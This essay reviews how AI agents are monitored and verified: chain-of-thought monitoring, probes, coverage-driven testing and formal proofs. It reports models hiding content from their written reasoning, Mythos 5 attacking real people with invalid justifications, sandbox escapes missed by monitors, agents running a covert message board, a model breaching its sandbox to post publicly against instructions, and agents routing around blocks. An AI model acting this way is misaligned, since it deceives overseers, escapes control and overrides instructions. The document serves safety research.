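A model's written reasoning is also a reduced description of its computation. The network calculates many thousands of values for every word it writes, and the text may leave out those that determined its answer. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) recommends monitoring this text alongside other safety methods, but warns that the ability to do so may be easily lost.

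AISI's December findings suggest that monitoring a model's written reasoning is becoming less reliable. One test measured how hard a math problem a model could solve without writing out any steps. GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, compared with about 6 minutes for earlier models. Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when instructed to, though they still had difficulty doing so consistently over tens of thousands of words. The tests don't show how often models leave content out without being instructed to. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* had described the lack of such control as reassuring.

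OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reports that better text prediction in early training and some changes to a network's architecture improve a model's ability to reason without written steps. It also reports that reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can increase a model's control over what its written reasoning contains. The researchers call these two abilities imperfect proxies for how easy a model is to monitor, but they expect monitoring through written reasoning to become harder as models improve.

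A model can also write extensive reasoning that explains its actions poorly. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026) examines an incident in which Mythos 5 tried to attack real people during a cybersecurity test. In simulated repeats, the model often reasoned that its targets were part of the simulation and justified this with invalid arguments. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. A monitor that accepted the written justification would have misjudged the action.

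Monitors that see only an agent's actions, and not its reasoning, also miss some misbehavior. AISI tested a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards turned off. In the weakest simulated sandbox, 45% of the model's escape attempts succeeded without an alarm from an actions-only monitor, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The 45% figure excludes the 64% of runs in which the model refused to try, so undetected escapes made up about 16% of all runs. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complex actions, and AISI concludes that monitoring remains useful where misbehavior is hard to hide or takes long reasoning.

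Probes don't depend on what a model writes, which makes them more attractive as written reasoning becomes less informative. But researchers often use that reasoning to validate probes. Cooney and colleagues could tell which of their models were lying only because the models wrote down what they believed. If future models don't, researchers will need another way to tell when a model is lying before they can measure how well a probe detects lies.

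## Do chip verification methods carry over to AI systems?

Chip engineers rely on systematic testing and on proof, and specialists in each have argued that their methods can help with AI. Yoav Hollander makes the case for testing. He co-originated coverage-driven verification, which became the standard method for chips and is now common for self-driving cars. In his 2026 essay for Foretellix, *When is misalignment just a bug?*, he argues that many AI systems fail to do what people intend for the same reasons that ordinary engineered systems have bugs, so engineers could find and fix those failures with familiar methods. He doesn't extend the claim to strategic deception.

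### Sampling situations systematically

Coverage-driven verification is a loop:

1. Engineers list the dimensions along which situations vary. For a self-driving car, these include the weather, the type of road and how other drivers behave.
2. They generate situations that combine values from different dimensions, choosing the remaining details at random.
3. They run the system in each situation, and automatic checkers look for bad behavior.
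4. They record which combinations they have tried and where the system failed. The next round concentrates on gaps and weak areas, and a surprising fault may lead them to add a dimension.

Nobody can test every combination. Six dimensions with five values each have 15,625 combinations, but only 375 pairs of values from different dimensions. Each test covers 15 pairs, so 25 well-chosen tests can cover all 375.

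Hollander's main example is a future medical system that diagnoses patients and calls in a human doctor when necessary. Its developers want it to take extra care with severe cases. In training, however, the cases with a doctor present were also the more severe ones, so the system learned to take extra care when a doctor is present:

| | Doctor present | No doctor present |
|---|---|---|
| **Severe case** | Both rules: extra care (common in training) | Intended rule: extra care. Learned rule: ordinary care (rare) |
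| **Mild case** | Intended rule: ordinary care. Learned rule: extra care (rare) | Both rules: ordinary care (common in training) |

The top right cell exposes the dangerous mistake. The rules also give different results in the bottom left cell, but there the system only wastes effort, which a safety test might ignore. Suppose severe cases without a doctor make up 0.2% of real cases. A random sample of 1,000 would contain about two of them, with a 14% chance of containing none. A coverage plan could assign 250 tests to these cases.

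The networks that classified handwritten digits by ink color had the same fault. In both examples, engineers can find the fault only by varying the feature the system wrongly relied on, so either someone has to include that feature in the list or the generator has to happen to vary it.

Testing a situation also achieves little if no checker looks for the failure. Foretellix's *V&V takes on "Pacing the frontier"* gives the example of OpenAI agents that began running a covert message board inside an internal software repository in early May 2026. OpenAI wiped the board in July without knowing it existed, and the agents rebuilt it within days. Hollander attributes the long delay in finding the board to a missing checker rather than a lenient one.

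Hollander has also applied the method to an incident that OpenAI reported in July 2026. OpenAI told an internal model to post its results only to Slack, but the task materials said to submit them on GitHub, a public site for code. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox, then posted the results publicly. OpenAI's Model Spec, its published rules for model behavior, already covered such conflicts. In *V&V takes on OpenAI's long-horizon incidents* (2026), Hollander reports that OpenAI's public tests include 47 prompts for the general rule about whose instructions take priority, but none for the clause on when users implicitly give authority to a tool's output or the clauses on confirming before an irreversible action. OpenAI measures agents' behavior with internal tests, so these counts show a gap only in the public tests.

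OpenAI tested its new safeguards by replaying the environments where the model had misbehaved. Hollander would also vary where an instruction comes from, whether the action is reversible, and when in the run the conflict occurs. Three sources, two reversibility options, and three stages give 18 combinations, and replaying one incident covers only one of them. This is useful evidence that a coverage map can reveal missing tests. But his broader argument relies on analogy with chips and cars, not on experiments showing that the method makes AI models safer.

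### Faults in the requirements and faults in the system

Hollander distinguishes specification errors from implementation errors. The medical system would have a specification error if it marked borderline symptoms as resolved because this raised its score and nobody had told it not to. In an implementation error, the requirement is clear but the system doesn't meet it, often because its training examples were too limited, as when it fails to diagnose a rare disease that never appeared in training. Taking cues from the doctor's presence would also be an implementation error if the developers had stated the rule about severity.

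More training can fix an implementation error, but it may make a system worse if the requirement it is trained on is faulty. Specification errors are also harder to anticipate. In *Spec bugs*, Hollander (2025) describes a delivery robot that stood still and blocked a wheelchair user from getting off a street crossing. Its designers had presumably thought about collisions, but no one had considered that a robot doing nothing could be unsafe. In his experience, such errors do far more damage than implementation errors and are obvious only after someone finds them.

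### When testers stop finding faults

Suppose testers find 40 faults in the first week, then 20, 10 and 5. Hollander gives three possible explanations, and more than one may be true:

- The system has become good enough that the remaining risk is acceptable.
- The testing process is stuck. It may be missing whole kinds of situations, or the tests may have some feature that the system responds to.
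- The system is adapting strategically to the tests.

Testers can't distinguish these possibilities from the weekly totals. If a new dimension produces 30 faults, the process was stuck. Testers can also compare pairs of situations that differ only in signs of oversight, and repeat the comparison on saved versions from earlier in training. A difference that appears during training and then grows would be a warning, though an innocent correlation like the one in the medical example could also cause it. Hollander thinks clearing away ordinary faults first makes such evidence easier to interpret.

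### Moving a hard specification inside a proof

Adam Chlipala, a computer scientist who builds systems with machine-checked proofs, argued in August 2026 that complex specifications are the biggest risk in verification. If a specification has *N* concerns and any two can interact, the proof may need a separate case for each pair:

$$\frac{N(N-1)}{2}$$

The number of pairs of concerns grows on the order of *N*<sup>2</sup>. Ten concerns make 45 pairs, and 100 make 4,950. A specification that tried to define human values would be especially risky, because evolution did not shape those values to be easy to express in code.

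His remedy is to prove something larger. *Simplifying Alignment by Expanding Scope* describes a computer as a stack of layers, with a specification between each layer and the next. Suppose a program tries to read the 101st item in a list of 100. The programmer may assume this returns a harmless default value. The compiler, which translates the program for the machine, may treat such a read as an error that permits it to do anything, even remove a later safety check. Two teams could each prove their layer correct under their own assumption, but one proof would fail if they tried to combine them.

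Once a combined proof succeeds, errors in the middle specifications can't affect the final guarantee. People need to trust only the top and bottom specifications, much as nobody has to trust the intermediate models in TheoremV. Chlipala's projects include an internet-connected lightbulb with a single proof covering all its digital parts, including the processor.

Chlipala hopes that a top-level specification for AI might avoid mentioning people, leaving any models of people inside the proof. But nobody has a statement of what a general assistant should do that is as simple and complete as the one designers can give for the lightbulb, and he acknowledges that people may not manage to write one. Existing proofs of this kind also assume perfect knowledge of the bottom layer, while an AI agent acts in a world that its designers understand only partly.

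### Proposals for guaranteed safety

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) proposes three components. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier then proves that the system meets the specification according to the world model, or puts a limit on the probability that it doesn't.

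They consider testing alone insufficient because its results apply only while conditions stay the same. If a self-driving car covers a million miles without a failure, its failure rate is probably low on similar roads. But once other drivers get used to such cars, they may drive more aggressively around them, and the old result would no longer apply.

*Formal Verification is Overrated* (Hatfield-Dodds, 2024) objects that this only moves the problem, because someone still has to show that the world model matches the world. *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (Andrew Dickson) makes a similar point. The guarantee for the Perseverance Mars lander, for example, covered its software but not the physical landing.

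Nora Ammann, one of the framework's authors, answers in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* that the model can be imprecise as long as it is cautious. It might predict only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees. Let *R* be everything that could really happen, *M* everything the model allows, and *S* everything that is safe. Then

$$R \subseteq M \ \text{ and } \ M \subseteq S \quad \text{imply} \quad R \subseteq S$$

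This is the reasoning behind grouping a circuit's states, where extra behaviors cause false alarms but don't hide real errors. The tool constructs *M* from the circuit's design, so *R* ⊆ *M* is certain. For the physical world, *R* ⊆ *M* is an empirical claim, and proving *M* ⊆ *S* provides no evidence for it. Ammann would add a monitor that compares observations with the model and switches to a simpler backup system when they disagree. That works if the disagreement appears early enough for the backup to recover.

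The two sides also disagree about what such models can cover. Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro proposed in *Provably safe systems* (2023) that machines for making DNA should require a proof of safety before they operate. Hatfield-Dodds thinks this would take roughly a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Ammann replies that a cautious model could reject any virus whose proteins might get it into human cells, though it would also reject some useful gene therapies. She concedes that the approach suits power grids and supply chains better than chatbots, because language is too open-ended for a formal definition of safety.

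*Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) proves that once cases become complex enough, no finite verifier can certify every one that complies with a policy. Such a verifier would fail to certify some safe systems, but the result doesn't imply that it would approve unsafe ones. Designers can also avoid such complex cases. In the comments on *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, a proponent of formal verification argues that people should design systems so that their safety can be verified, instead of expecting to verify any system.

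One large program, run by the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), has already moved toward more familiar verification targets. It originally aimed to build agreement that powerful AI should operate only behind a verified "gatekeeper". In the program's May 2026 thesis, *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann considers timely international agreement less likely and makes cybersecurity the initial focus. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, eight new projects will share £22 million to test whether AI can help prove that software and hardware in real use are secure. Most of this work involves verifying ordinary programs or circuits, even if an AI system wrote them, so the established methods apply directly.

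Evidence on controlling agents themselves is less encouraging. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi et al., 2026) reviews 38 studies of ways to specify, verify and enforce safe behavior. In one study of agents that handled transactions, a safeguard blocked 94% of unsafe actions, but in most settings agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly. When the safeguard blocked one unsafe route, the agents found others. Dantas and colleagues rate the certainty of most of the field's main findings as very low.

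### Is there an independent reference?

The IEEE standard for floating-point arithmetic doesn't depend on any particular divider circuit, so engineers can use it to check a divider's results. Some AI agent tasks have a similar reference. If an agent translates a program into another language, the old program shows what the new one should do.

Most tasks don't come with a specification. Hollander notes that even for self-driving cars, developers of systems trained as a single network may start with little more than "imitate good human drivers, but drive even safer". The situations and checks they add later gradually become the specification. It can steadily improve, but it always leaves out whatever the developers haven't yet thought of.

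Developers can have other AI models supply the missing judgment, but those models may share the first one's mistakes, and adding more models won't remove a shared mistake. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of ten research papers that each suggest a new model is safe but all rely on one unproven theory of how models behave. Hollander recommends using checkers from different model families and rewording the material before the checker reads it. This should help, though models from different companies learn from much of the same text.

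### Is the map known?

An engineer checking a circuit can specify which register stands for which number, but to check an AI agent, someone has to translate a rule such as "don't harm the customer" into statements about files, payments and messages.

Language models do not yet reliably translate ordinary language into formal statements. On one benchmark that Dantas and colleagues review, only 24.8% to 34.2% of translations into a formal planning language had the right meaning. Translations are usually valid formal statements, so a verifier would accept them and could correctly prove something other than what the person meant. Newer models may do much better, but people who rely on a translation still need some way to check its meaning.

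Another option is to prove properties only where the map between the overseer's model and the agent's behavior is simple. *Containment Verification* (2026) covers properties of an agent's typed actions, which are requests in a fixed format, such as a request to send a certain file to a certain address. Developers design the format, so they know what each request means to the software. They can prove that a file never goes to an unapproved address, but not that an email won't mislead its reader. The proof also applies to a simplified model of the software, not the running Python code. In one test, the proof passed all three of its automatic checks even though nothing monitored safety while the program ran.

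*Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes that agents learn a world model together with a simpler symbolic version that software can verify. It cites earlier work in which researchers could measure the error between a learned model and its environment. If such measurement becomes possible for complex environments, developers could estimate how inaccurate the learned model is, which they cannot do now.

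### Can engineers inspect the state?

In a simulation, chip engineers can read every register, put the circuit into any state and run it again. Developers can similarly read all of a neural network's weights and activations, save its state and restore it. In this respect, a network is easier to study than a bridge or a patient.

Someone can read a model's weights without knowing what they mean, and a proof about the model's behavior would have to account for every weight. Hatfield-Dodds points out that even a model with a few billion weights is far too large for formal verification tools. Treating the model's rounded numbers as exact would simplify the task, but the conclusions might then be false of the real network. An agent's environment also includes websites and people, which no one can restore to an earlier state.

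Coverage-driven verification does not need most of this access. Testers need to control the situation and observe the behavior, and they already test self-driving systems that have no separate components to examine this way. Limited access to what a network's internals mean is therefore a bigger obstacle to proof than to testing.

### Does the system adapt to the checker?

A circuit doesn't change because someone is checking it. Its designers fix the faults they find, so the remaining faults tend to be hard to find, but this effect is much weaker than that of training a system to earn the checker's approval.

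Bowkis and colleagues argue that such training concentrates errors where reviewers are least likely to notice them. Suppose an AI research agent makes 50 obvious mistakes, which reviewers catch 90% of the time, and 50 subtle ones, which they catch 10% of the time. If training eliminates exactly the mistakes they catch, the totals change like this:

| Round | Obvious mistakes | Subtle mistakes | Caught | Share caught |
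|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50% |
| 2 | 5 | 45 | 9 | 18% |
| 3 | 0.5 | 40.5 | 4.5 | 11% |

Discoveries fall by more than 90%, while mistakes fall by only 59%. This can happen even if the agent doesn't know that anyone is reviewing its work. The same could happen with a chip, but training can also add subtle mistakes, because work that wrongly looks correct earns as much approval as correct work.

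Bowkis and colleagues add that AI systems may make mistakes unlike those of people. An agent might name a file *scheming_test.py*, revealing the test's purpose to the model being tested, which a human researcher would be unlikely to do. In many fields, later experience corrects what reviewers miss. But if a powerful AI system is mistakenly judged safe, people may discover the mistake only after deploying the system.

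Supporters of formal methods reply that a proof is much harder to game than a reviewer. Tegmark and Omohundro observe that even the most powerful AI can't prove a false theorem. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple argues that a model in training can't earn the reward by handling only the tested cases, because a proof has to cover every case. Chlipala argues in *Subversion Resistance for Free from Formal Verification* that a proof can rule out attacks that nobody anticipated, provided the specification is right. If the specification is incomplete, a system trained to produce provable designs could still exploit the gap, as when a divisor circuit meets its requirement by always returning 1.

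A reader of Hollander's essay on LessWrong objected that, for a capable and deceptive model, the only variable that matters is whether it is in a test, and testers can't easily vary that from inside a test. Hollander agrees that coverage is not enough against a fully formed adversary. But he expects deception to develop in stages, so comparing saved versions of a model might catch it early. This would require deception to develop gradually during training and the early versions not to recognize the comparisons as tests. He also points out that models recognize tests from a set of cues, such as unrealistic names or data, which testers can measure and reduce. Engineers can also run coverage-driven tests on the monitors and containment around a model, and those tests don't require the model to believe its situation is real.
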